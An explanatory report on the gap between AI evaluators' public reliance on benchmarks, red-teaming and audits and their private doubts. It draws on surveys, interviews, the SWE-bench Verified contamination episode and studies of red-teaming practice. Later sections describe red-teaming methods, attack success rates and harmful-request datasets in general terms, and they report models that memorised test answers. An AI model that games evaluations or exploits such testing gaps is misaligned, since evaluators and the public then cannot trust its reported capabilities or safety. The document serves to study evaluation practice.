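# Private doubt among AI evaluators about the methods they publicly rely on

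## What does it mean to rely on a test in public and doubt it in private?

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do, how they fail and what harm they could cause. Developers, academics, government institutes and specialist firms run the tests and publish the results as scores, reports and audits. Other people use the results to choose a product, decide whether a model is ready for release, or enforce a rule. Many of the people who produce the results say in anonymous surveys and confidential interviews, and occasionally in signed statements, that the numbers do not support the conclusions others draw from them. A *practitioner* is anyone whose work includes building, running or reporting tests of AI systems, such as an engineer who runs a company's test suite or an auditor who signs a certificate.

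### Three kinds of test, and the people who act on them

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. University researchers and AI companies write most of them. Running one is fairly cheap because a computer can ask the questions and mark the answers. Developers run benchmarks repeatedly while building a model, and the scores then go into launch announcements and marketing.

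*Red-teaming* means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Both the developer's staff and outside specialists do it. It depends on human ingenuity and mainly produces a description of what went wrong. The developer is usually the first to act on that description, by fixing or delaying the system.

An *audit* is an examination of a system or company against some standard, usually by an outsider. One common form is the *bias audit*, which checks whether a system treats groups of people differently and is often required by law. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much broader audit for the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, in which outside experts would use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims. They expect users, policymakers, investors and insurers to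 depend on the findings.

These kinds of evaluation overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that audits can draw on benchmarks and hands-on testing. A weakness in a benchmark can therefore affect an audit that cites it. A *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks, may use a benchmark, red-teaming or both. Developers describe their tests and results in a *system card*, a report they publish with the model.

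Governments now act on these documents. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells US federal agencies what to request when they buy a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. Agencies must ask for a model, system or data card, which Vought notes often includes benchmark scores. They can also ask for the results of the seller's bias evaluations and for information about its red-teaming. The memo addresses truthfulness and political neutrality rather than safety, but it tells agencies to treat the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so a contract can depend on this documentation. The European Union's AI Act also provides for the use of benchmarks, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists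 those uses article by article. Benchmarks are to help show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk".

### What a score measures

Whether people can rely on a result in this way depends largely on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

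Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, discuss GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of how well a model does grade-school maths. It is a weaker measure of "logical reasoning", because the score also partly reflects how well the model reads and calculates. Models have also done significantly worse on new questions of a similar kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data. A careful practitioner could therefore accept the score as a measure of school maths while doubting that it measures reasoning.

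### When a doubt makes a gap

*Public reliance* is publishing a method's result, or acting on it, as evidence for a claim. *Private doubt* is a practitioner's belief, voiced in confidence or outside the report, that a method does not support the use people make of its result. Together they make a gap only if all of the following hold:

- the person or group with the doubt also reports the result or acts on it;
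- the doubt concerns the use of the result, and not just whether someone added up the marks correctly;
- the doubt is missing from the place where the result appears.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 400 exam questions in chemistry and it answers 40% of them correctly. In its system card, the company presents the score as evidence that the model could not help an amateur make a weapon. The evaluator, who helped write the card, tells a friend that exam questions reveal little about this, because an amateur's real difficulties come in the laboratory. The card doesn't mention this doubt.

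If the evaluator had changed the score from 40% to 30%, that would be fraud. But here the evaluator need not have lied, because the score is correct and the evaluator may well believe, for other reasons, that the model is harmless. Some gaps between public reliance and private doubt do come close to lying. *Preference falsification* is publicly stating a view one does not hold because one expects social or material penalties for saying what one thinks. An evaluator who doubted the test but praised it in the card for fear of losing a job would be doing this. The gap alone does not prove that the evaluator had such a motive.

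Suppose the card had mentioned that the test had only 400 questions, all in English. Technical reports often include such remarks, and they are useful, but readers can't learn from them that the evaluator thinks the test measures the wrong thing. A statement of limits closes the gap between what the evaluator says publicly and believes privately only if it states that doubt. If the doubter were a professor with no part in the test, the case would be an ordinary disagreement between two people. Groups are harder to judge because a safety team may contain both believers and sceptics. One sceptic does not put the whole team in the evaluator's position, because the doubt has to belong to people who are responsible for the report.

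There is a respectable argument that even a true gap can be harmless. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, defend the practice their title describes. Their main case is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who from 1907 to 1912 argued in print that X-rays consist largely of paired particles. In a private letter of 1910 he called this only the best model available and said he did not want to be dogmatic about it. The theory was false, and the work it provoked was valuable. Science divides its labour, Dang and Bright argue, and researchers publish claims partly so that others can test them; a rule that nobody may publish without belief would keep useful conjectures out of print. (Bragg's letter reads more like lukewarm commitment than disbelief, though their general argument does not depend on him.)

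However, they limit this licence to what scientists tell other scientists. Testimony to policymakers, such as the UN climate panel's assessment reports, falls under a different standard. Their defence therefore fits a benchmark paper at a machine-learning conference fairly well, but not a system card read by a purchasing officer, who won't be doing follow-up experiments.

### If the criticism is in print, how can the doubt be private?

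Many published papers criticize AI tests, so "private" seems like the wrong word. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that are mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. More than half date from 2023 or later. They sort the complaints into nine groups, including careless data collection, weak construct validity, commercial pressure, gaming, and how quickly new models outgrow old tests.

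One image model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. In 2023 two researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on easy problems from a programming-contest site. It regularly solved those added before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Another team examined 24 prominent language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for repeating the results. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are not currently fit to be the only, or even the main, source of the assurances that policymakers want from them.

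This reaches policymakers too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for them with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world.

So the general weakness of AI tests is no secret. But a general warning about benchmarks does not tell a buyer which of the twelve scores in a brochure the seller's own staff would discount. Eriksson and colleagues also chose publications that set out to criticise benchmarks. They left out papers that introduce new ones because, they said, many of those question few if any of the assumptions behind benchmark testing. They counted papers, so their count cannot show how many of the people who report scores agree with the critics. It also does not cover red-teaming.

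Papers that introduce benchmarks contain much less discussion of validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 of them from leading conferences. Of those papers, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Omitting evidence of validity doesn't show that researchers privately doubted their benchmark, since some may have thought its validity too obvious to argue for.

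Doubts may stay private partly because nobody asks about them. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, drew 22 recurring concerns from 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024, then looked for each in the checklists that authors complete for two major venues, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The ACL checklist covers eight of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist covers six. Neither has a separate item for construct validity. Both include a question about the limits of authors' claims, so authors can report their doubts there, but they have to raise them on their own initiative.

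Outside research, evaluators have even less prompting to disclose doubts. Under Vought's memo, an agency may ask how a seller carried out its bias tests, but the memo includes no request for the seller's opinion on whether those tests measure bias. A researcher can therefore explain in a workshop paper why a benchmark is misleading, while the researcher's employer publishes the score without that explanation in the system card that buyers read. Brundage and colleagues add that developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information, and that readers can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. If a report mentions no doubts, outside readers cannot tell whether its writers had any.

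### Ranking the evidence

Evidence of private doubt therefore has to come from outside the reports. Of the four main sources, anonymous surveys are the best guide to how common such doubts are, followed by confidential interviews, then what people use for their own decisions, and finally signed statements.

If a survey is truly anonymous, respondents risk little by being frank, and the researcher can learn what proportion of them have doubts. A survey can also ask people both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Researchers need both answers to detect *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think most others do not. But people with a grievance may be more eager to reply, and researchers can seldom tell from a ticked box which report the respondent had in mind. Someone who distrusts benchmarks in general may still write candid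 reports about them.

An interviewer can ask about a particular report and what exactly the person doubts. Because few people are interviewed, interviews are good for establishing that a doubt exists and what it consists of, but poor for estimating how many people share it. A subtler difficulty appears in *Contexts of scientific discourse*, a 1984 book chapter in which the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay compared what biochemists wrote in papers with what the same people said in interviews. One biochemist, called Spender in the chapter, had published a measurement as if earlier findings were uncontroversial. When the interviewer asked whether anyone had doubted the earlier figures, he answered, "You bet there were." He also said that a methods section is supposed to let other laboratories reproduce the work, but that this is impossible.

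The close resemblance to AI evaluation suggests that the gap between public reliance and private doubt is older than the field. But Gilbert and Mulkay found that scientists describe the same work one way on paper and another in conversation, with patterns in both, and they did not treat the interview version as the true one. Some of the scepticism in an interview may come from the setting, so a doubt specific enough to check against the report is more useful than general disillusion.

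What evaluators do is harder to dismiss as conversational habit than what they say. A team that publishes benchmark scores but picks its own model by reading sample outputs probably doesn't trust the scores much. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports such informal "vibe checks" among people who build products on language models. But vibe checks are shaky evidence of distrust, because a benchmark can compare models fairly and still not help anyone decide whether one hospital's transcription tool works. Researchers also learn about these habits mostly by asking people, which brings back the problems of interviews.

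People who sign a statement of doubt can lose goodwill or future contracts, so a signature is decent evidence that the signer holds the doubt. It is a poor guide to what others think, since those with the most to lose are the least likely to sign. Signers may also not agree with the whole text. Brundage and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty, state that no author except Brundage necessarily endorses every claim in their paper. A signed doubt is no longer private once it appears, so it is part of a gap between what evaluators say publicly and privately only if the signer's own test reports still leave it out.

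## Do the people who report benchmark scores trust them?

Companies choose which benchmark scores to publicize when they announce a new model. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) read the press releases and blog posts in which 11 major developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, announced 139 models during 2025. They recorded every benchmark they found, 231 in total. All but 27 of the releases highlighted at least one.

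The developers rarely chose the same benchmarks. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most popular in 24.5%. Someone comparing two rival models may therefore find few benchmarks with reported scores for both.

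Developers also disagree about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers have moved further from the original purpose of GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that a non-expert can't answer with a web search. It was written for experiments on how people might check answers they can't easily verify, but developers now highlight it as a measure of general knowledge and reasoning. It was the second most popular benchmark of the year. Thirty-six of the benchmarks were created wholly or partly by a developer that used them to test its own models.

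None of the 231 benchmarks concerned safety or bias. Developers usually keep those results for their system cards, which Baack and colleagues excluded, so the dataset covers what companies advertise rather than everything they disclose.

Published criticism did little to slow the spread of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the most popular benchmarks. The test consists of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of them. More than 60% of the announcements that mention the benchmark came after that review. This does not prove that the criticism had no effect, because the benchmark was new that year and might have spread even faster without it. It also does not show whether the people who ran the test believed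 FutureHouse.

### Surveys from 2022 and 2023

For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people from 12 organisations, then surveyed 61, about how they evaluate the text-generating systems they build or study. Many of the questions concerned automatic metrics, which are formulas computers use to score text. One of the best known, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words a machine's translation shares with a human one. A metric is only the scoring half of a benchmark, but it raises the same problem of construct validity.

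In the survey, 85% said they always or often used automatic metrics, but only 50% agreed or strongly agreed that such metrics are a reliable way to assess these systems. The difference does not necessarily mean that 35% of these people used metrics they distrusted.

That would be a mistake, because the percentages come from separate questions and Zhou and colleagues do not report how each person answered the two together. If the same people answered both questions, the share who used metrics often but did not agree that they are reliable is between 35% and 50%. It is 35% if everyone who thought metrics reliable also used them often, and 50% if everyone who used them infrequently thought them reliable.

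Even this range does not measure distrust. Someone who declines to agree that metrics are reliable may have no firm view. The question also covered automatic metrics as a class, so a respondent could think little of BLEU while relying on a different metric that suited the job. Respondents who used a metric also may not have rested their claims on it, since 89% said they always or often used some form of human evaluation as well. The survey shows both heavy use of metrics and limited confidence in them within this group, but not how many people combined the two.

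Some interviewees doubted the metrics they knew. One would not approve a language model based on a good BLEU score alone. Another had collected many metrics because "they all have issues". In the survey, 54% thought it was good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. That makes sense if no single metric deserves much trust, but combining several bad metrics doesn't necessarily produce a good measure.

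Respondents had more faith in methods that they could not always use. Some 89% thought that data on how people use a released system was a reliable basis for evaluation, but only 30% ran evaluations with users of a released system. Among academics the figure was 12%. At least part of the reliance on weaker methods therefore came from lack of access to better ones, which is a less embarrassing explanation than insincerity. (Other reasons for continued use come later.)

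Zhou and colleagues call their percentages only indicative. They recruited in English through their own contacts and social media, and about half of the respondents worked solely in academia. The study also predates ChatGPT, and word-matching formulas such as BLEU are quite different from the exam-style benchmarks that developers now report. A separate 2022 survey of language-processing researchers also asked them to guess what their colleagues believed.

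Two members of the same team, Hal Daumé and Su Lin Blodgett, worked on a second survey, this one directly about benchmarks. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked 46 practitioners about eight language tasks, including translation, summarisation and question answering. Respondents rated each task they knew from 1 to 6 on how clearly the field defines it and how good its usual datasets and metrics are.

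No task got full marks for clarity from every respondent. Respondents thought translation was fairly well defined, but they were much less sure about sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Clarity scores for both of these tasks ranged from 2 to 6. Respondents generally thought better of a task's benchmarks when they thought the field had defined the task clearly.

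Better data cannot remove every doubt about a benchmark. Two people can find no errors in a sentiment benchmark and still disagree about whether it measures sentiment, because they mean different things by the word. Subramonian and colleagues separate such disputes from complaints about execution, such as a poor choice of metric. They also concede that respondents may have confused the two, rating benchmarks lower only because the task seemed vague.

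Of the 46 respondents, 32 were academic researchers and only six worked on deployed systems. To keep the survey reasonably short, Subramonian and colleagues asked about a task's benchmarks in general, so a low rating can't be matched to a particular published score.

### What a good score settles

Doubt about a benchmark matters more to some users than to others. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but they disagreed about what they could conclude from a better score.

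For the researchers, a benchmark score often settled the matter. One, who led an AI team, said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published". A PhD student said that the goal in academia is to "just push the number higher", and that the job would be impossible without benchmarks, because everyone in the field knows they are measuring the same thing. Researchers can use a benchmark to compare methods even if they doubt that it measures something as broad as reasoning, as long as everyone uses the same one.

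People who worked on products had to decide whether a model was good enough to release, and they could not decide that from a ranking. A software developer said that colleagues made small changes to code because of benchmark scores, but that he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on them. A research scientist who built safety tests became "very nervous" when others proposed to launch because of a benchmark, since nobody can know in advance how people will use the model. The policy researchers faced a similar problem. One explained that governments need to know what a system can do in absolute terms, and that benchmarks mostly show whether it does better than another system.

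A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful to track in one person from week to week but is little help in judging which of two people is healthier.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low benchmark score can stop a release, but a high score does not guarantee one. Treating the scores this way is consistent because the two results need different assumptions. Suppose a team updates its speech-recognition model, and its error rate on a familiar test jumps from 5% to 12%. The team can conclude that something has probably broken without believing that the test represents every customer. If the error rate instead falls to 3%, the team can release the model on that evidence only if the test resembles what customers will say, including their accents and background noise. A model can also score well because the answers were in its training data.

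The interviews give mixed evidence on whether a bad score can stop a release. One research engineer called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project, and the scientist who built safety tests recalled working late nights to replace a version of a model after disappointing scores. But the software developer had never seen a benchmark score lead to a launch or prevent one. A bad score seems to lead to an investigation more often than it stops a release by itself.

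Some interviewees were satisfied with their benchmarks. A developer of speech-recognition models found them essential because the usual metric counts wrongly transcribed words, which is very close to what users care about. Doubts were strongest where a test substituted for something harder to observe. A researcher working on medical AI said that multiple-choice questions had poorly predicted how models perform in a clinic.

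The software developer was particularly scathing about MMLU, a 2020 benchmark of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects. He said anyone who read the questions would realise "that they are awful", and that some were wrong. Companies have continued to report it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU among the benchmarks in the February 2026 releases of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nothing connects the developer with either release, so this is an ordinary disagreement between him and the companies.

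The same caution applies to most of these interviews. Hardy and colleagues spoke mainly to people who use scores, and did not compare the interviewees' answers with anything they had published. They recruited through contacts, referrals and posts on LinkedIn and X, and 16 of the 19 interviewees were men. Several interviewees were building their own benchmarks, which may have made them more inclined to criticize existing ones.

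### Developers who do not use published safety benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of published safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. These benchmarks measure how often a model produces harmful output, such as hate speech or bad mental-health advice. Four of the developers worked in industry at the time and one in academia.

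The developers said such benchmarks are for measuring progress, comparing models and holding companies to account. But those in industry said they evaluate the safety of real products using red-teaming, records of what users typed, and user feedback, not published benchmarks. One contrasted this system, which "constantly adapts", with the fixed tests that people publish at conferences.

Two of them doubted that safety benchmarks mean much. One, who had over ten years' experience in evaluation, said that nothing in particular follows from a good or bad score, except that a company can declare its product fine. He thought companies often develop and publicise such tests as part of a "PR campaign". The other had found many safety benchmarks "quite lacking" and worried that they could give developers a false sense of safety.

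The experienced evaluator argued that a test question stops being valid once its author shares it, because developers will collect it in their training data and models will stop failing it. He therefore gave each dataset he published an estimated expiry date and updated his benchmark regularly. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, although they knew the tests were becoming outdated. One had meant to maintain his, but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it. The academic had a more basic problem. Even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful, and they needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reach acceptable agreement.

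Of all the interviews and surveys here, these come closest to showing a gap between public reliance and private doubt. People who publish safety tests, or work with those who do, evaluate products by other means and question in confidence what the tests are worth. However, Li and colleagues did not check whether the developers had already stated these doubts in their benchmark papers. They do cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed some uncertainty about how to label individual items. But acknowledging that raters disagreed about certain answers is much milder than doubting that the final score has a clear meaning.

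Li and colleagues recruited their five interviewees mostly from their own professional network and warn that the interviewees may have wanted to appear competent. Industry staff also have a reason to speak well of their companies' internal methods, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Their preference for those methods is good evidence that they find published benchmarks inadequate for their work, but poor evidence that the internal methods are better.

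### SWE-bench Verified

One company published doubts under its own name about a prominent benchmark, SWE-bench. Academic researchers released SWE-bench in 2023 to test whether a model can fix real software. Each task gives the model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code, and the model has to write a change that solves the problem. Two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, then check that the change works and that it hasn't broken anything else.

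OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, which tracks dangerous capabilities, as one of several signs that a model could act autonomously. Its staff found that some tasks were unfair. One required solutions to reproduce the exact wording of a warning message that the model had no way of knowing. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI tried to fix this with the benchmark's creators. OpenAI paid for a review in which 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks, with three of them judging each one. It removed every task in which any of the three saw a serious fault, 68.3% of the total, and drew the final 500 from the rest. GPT-4o, then its leading model, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one.

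The new version quickly became popular. Baack and colleagues rank it as the seventh most popular benchmark among those that developers highlighted in 2025, and the fourth most popular for closed models.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and recommended that other developers stop too.

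The first was that many of the tests were still unfair. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required a detail missing from the task description. For example, one task was to change a diagram-drawing tool, but the tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation". In other cases, the tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

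The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or roughly 16% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the rest in this way. Even 16% is well above the estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which had said it was confident that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because three people had checked each one. Epoch AI's judgment was sincere but too optimistic, which shows that people can rely on a wrong number without privately doubting it.

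OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question another of its models, GPT-5.2, as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix, or the exact text of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini could recite details of both when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included information about a later version of the software.

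Unfair tests make a model look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better. Nobody can correct for both without knowing which tasks a model has memorised, so OpenAI concluded that rising scores no longer showed that models were getting better at programming.

OpenAI had already warned in the 2024 announcement that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated on these tasks. The warning appeared near the end, under limitations, and OpenAI and its competitors still made the score a standard part of their launches. OpenAI doesn't say when its staff went from expecting some contamination to thinking it had ruined the benchmark. It names GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, as an early sign, which would put the public statement within about three months of the discovery. If so, OpenAI made its doubts public fairly promptly. It also had little to lose by then, since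 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and the benchmark was no longer much use in a launch announcement.

At least one major developer kept reporting the score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, put the model at 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 80.8% for the previous version, according to *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, a summary by the software company Vellum. On a full set of 500 tasks, 87.6% means 62 failures, so Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It may have remembered the solutions or guessed what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been too harsh.

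Anthropic's decision to publish the figure doesn't show that its staff shared OpenAI's doubts. They may have disagreed with the audit, or thought the benchmark was still good enough to compare two of their own models, which is how most of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees used such scores. Epoch AI has taken a middle course by putting the label "Flawed" beside the benchmark's name on its page, *SWE-bench Verified*, so readers see the doubt alongside the results.

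In February, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, after finding fewer signs of contamination there. It checked the tests themselves only later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation later that year and did not name a replacement. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding models in mid-June, The Decoder reported.

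## What do red-teamers say about red-teaming in interviews?

The industry developers who doubted published safety benchmarks said they tested real products partly by red-teaming them. Red-teamers also have doubts about their own method, including how much it means when they find nothing. They also complain about employers and clients who restrict the testing or ignore the results. These complaints are separate from the doubts about the method, since a better method would not help a team whose manager has told it to stop.

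### From scoping to report

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise first choose which version of a system to test, which harms to look for and what will count as a failure. They then recruit a team and decide how much time, access and instruction to give it. The team tries to make the system fail, usually by typing requests and adapting to the replies, and keeps a record. Someone analyses the record, writes a report and passes it to the people who can change the system.

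Organisers run red-teaming exercises in very different ways. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly documented exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used the results of one round to plan the next. Some chose specialists in fields such as healthcare, law and national security, and gave them few time limits. Others used crowdworkers, conference attendees or another language model. People with little time tended to return to the kinds of failure that were easiest to produce, so harder kinds could go untested.

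Organisers of three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful output they found, and one of the three released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what to disclose. A company can truthfully say "we red-teamed it" about one short session with volunteers, or about several rounds with specialists who had a version of the model without its safety features. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know who did the testing, for how long, with what access, and what happened afterwards.

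### Pressure on red teams in China

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Ten worked for technology companies, including two at firms that test other companies' systems. Five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. One team consisted of four part-time interns, and in a government project six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the "blue team", which defends the system.

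Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before release. Finding a serious problem at that point can mean expensive rebuilding and a late launch. Ren and colleagues describe three organisational problems, which they call resistance, mediocrity and inertia.

Red-teamers can meet resistance to findings that would require big changes. One contractor said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

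Another contractor had tested weather-prediction software. His team made up reports of weather disasters, and at first the leaders liked them enough to consider using them for publicity on social media. Then the team got into the systems behind the AI model through a flaw in the software's basic design, which the defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The contractor said of them, "They want the blue team to win."

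This is one person's account, and it is unclear who gave the order, because Ren and colleagues refer to "leadership" in one passage and to clients in another. But the account is specific in saying that someone in charge stopped the exercise because it had found a serious flaw. Ren and colleagues do not say whether the client later advertised the software as red-teamed, which would have been true but badly misleading.

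Mediocrity here means doing just enough to satisfy regulators. An engineer at an online shopping company said her firm would aim to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety. She reasoned that violations were common, regulators were unlikely to single the firm out, and being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

Some testers could look only for words on a list. One worked for a social media platform whose AI system wrote comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues each monitored a different set of keywords, and they did not discuss anything beyond those keywords. A risk-management expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor online opinion. His job was to try to get the chatbot to use any of them. Such a test can detect forbidden words fairly well, but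 it will miss a dangerous answer written in ordinary ones, so a pass is not evidence that the chatbot is safe.

Inertia is a failure to look in new places, often because the testers know the system or its developers too well. A university researcher said that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for weaknesses in the training and become less creative. The risk-management expert recalled a manager who told the team not to use any strategy already documented online because the engineers would have fixed it, though the team couldn't know that without trying.

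Most of these are complaints about how organisations use red-teaming. The interviewees had fewer doubts about the method itself, apart from its automated tools. Eleven of 15 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

The keyword lists reflect China's controls on online content and may have no close equivalent in other countries. Resistance is more likely than the lists to occur elsewhere, because a late discovery is expensive anywhere. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming. Junior staff can notice pressure from above but may not know the reasons for a manager's decision, and Ren and colleagues did not report the managers' side of these disputes. They found participants through social networks and referrals, so the interviews show that such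 things happen but not how often.

### What it means to find nothing

In 2025, the research institute Data & Society published a broader study, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and attended three public events, including a large exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023. All but one of the people they quote were interviewed in 2023. They include company staff, academics, contractors and college students who took part in the events, so not all are professional red-teamers. Most appear under pseudonyms.

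"Paras", whose company had enlisted him in red-teaming, compared it to a COVID-19 antigen test. A positive result probably means you have the disease, but a negative one doesn't mean you are healthy. "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe," he said. He thought proving safety required a separate stage of measurement, and that what should count as measurement was still "up for grabs".

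He was right to be cautious, because random checks can miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, and a team checks 2,000 conversations at random. The team has about an 82% chance (0.9999^2000) of seeing no dangerous answer. If the public then has a million conversations a day with the chatbot, about 100 of them will include a dangerous answer.

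Good red-teamers do better than random sampling because they look where they expect failures. But this also makes their success rate a poor guide to how often ordinary users will have the same problem. Paras made this point too, saying that red-teamers act like adversarial users, not normal ones. "David", an academic who audits algorithms, argued that trying to break a product before launch does not capture its effects in the world at all. He wanted researchers to study real users after launch as well.

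The interviewees disagreed about who should do the testing. "Zhì", an expert on AI governance, complained that companies were using outside firms to recruit people with no expertise in AI, and asked why anyone should think their results had "any validity". "Grace", another academic auditor, felt that experts like her were less representative of the people who would use these tools. Both could be right, because testing needs skilled people to find obscure flaws and typical users to show what will upset people like them. Will Pearce, a cybersecurity practitioner who appears under his own name, thought much so-called red-teaming was routine checking that companies should have done anyway.

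Others had more confidence in the method. "Jasmine", who worked on AI safety at a company, said that red-teaming made up for the lack of good evaluations of generative models, and called it "one of the very high fidelity ones". Her team still ran a full exercise only for major releases because of the time and cost.

### What counts as a successful attack

Some red-teamers try to make their work more repeatable by collecting harmful requests into datasets that anyone can run against a model. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of requests that produce a harmful answer. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or used such datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are much better evidence about research than about product testing.

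Their main doubts were about the method. Someone has to decide whether each answer is harmful, and there may be far too many answers for people to read. One participant had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Many participants therefore let a language model do the judging. An undergraduate who studied AI security found that such a judge could give different scores for the same request. He said that a method that inconsistent is a bad one and that "even if it is accurate, it cannot be trusted". He used three automatic judges, hoping they would make up for each other's faults. Another participant complained that researchers did not examine these judges closely enough before using them, but also said that people could not check every step. Eight of the 22 participants reported using some human evaluation.

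Human judges have difficulties too. A model may answer a dangerous request with instructions that don't work. Counting this as a successful attack exaggerates the danger, but not counting it hides that the model didn't refuse. One participant said that only a professional could judge whether certain answers about poisons were accurate. None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming.

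At least two participants used datasets they considered repetitive. One had drawn requests from AdvBench, a well-known collection, although he thought many of them differed only superficially. Another said much the same about BeaverTails, a larger dataset he had used to develop a new testing method. Repetition can distort the attack success rate. If 50 of 500 requests reword the same question, a model that fails on that question may fail 50 times, and fixing that weakness could lower the rate by ten percentage points.

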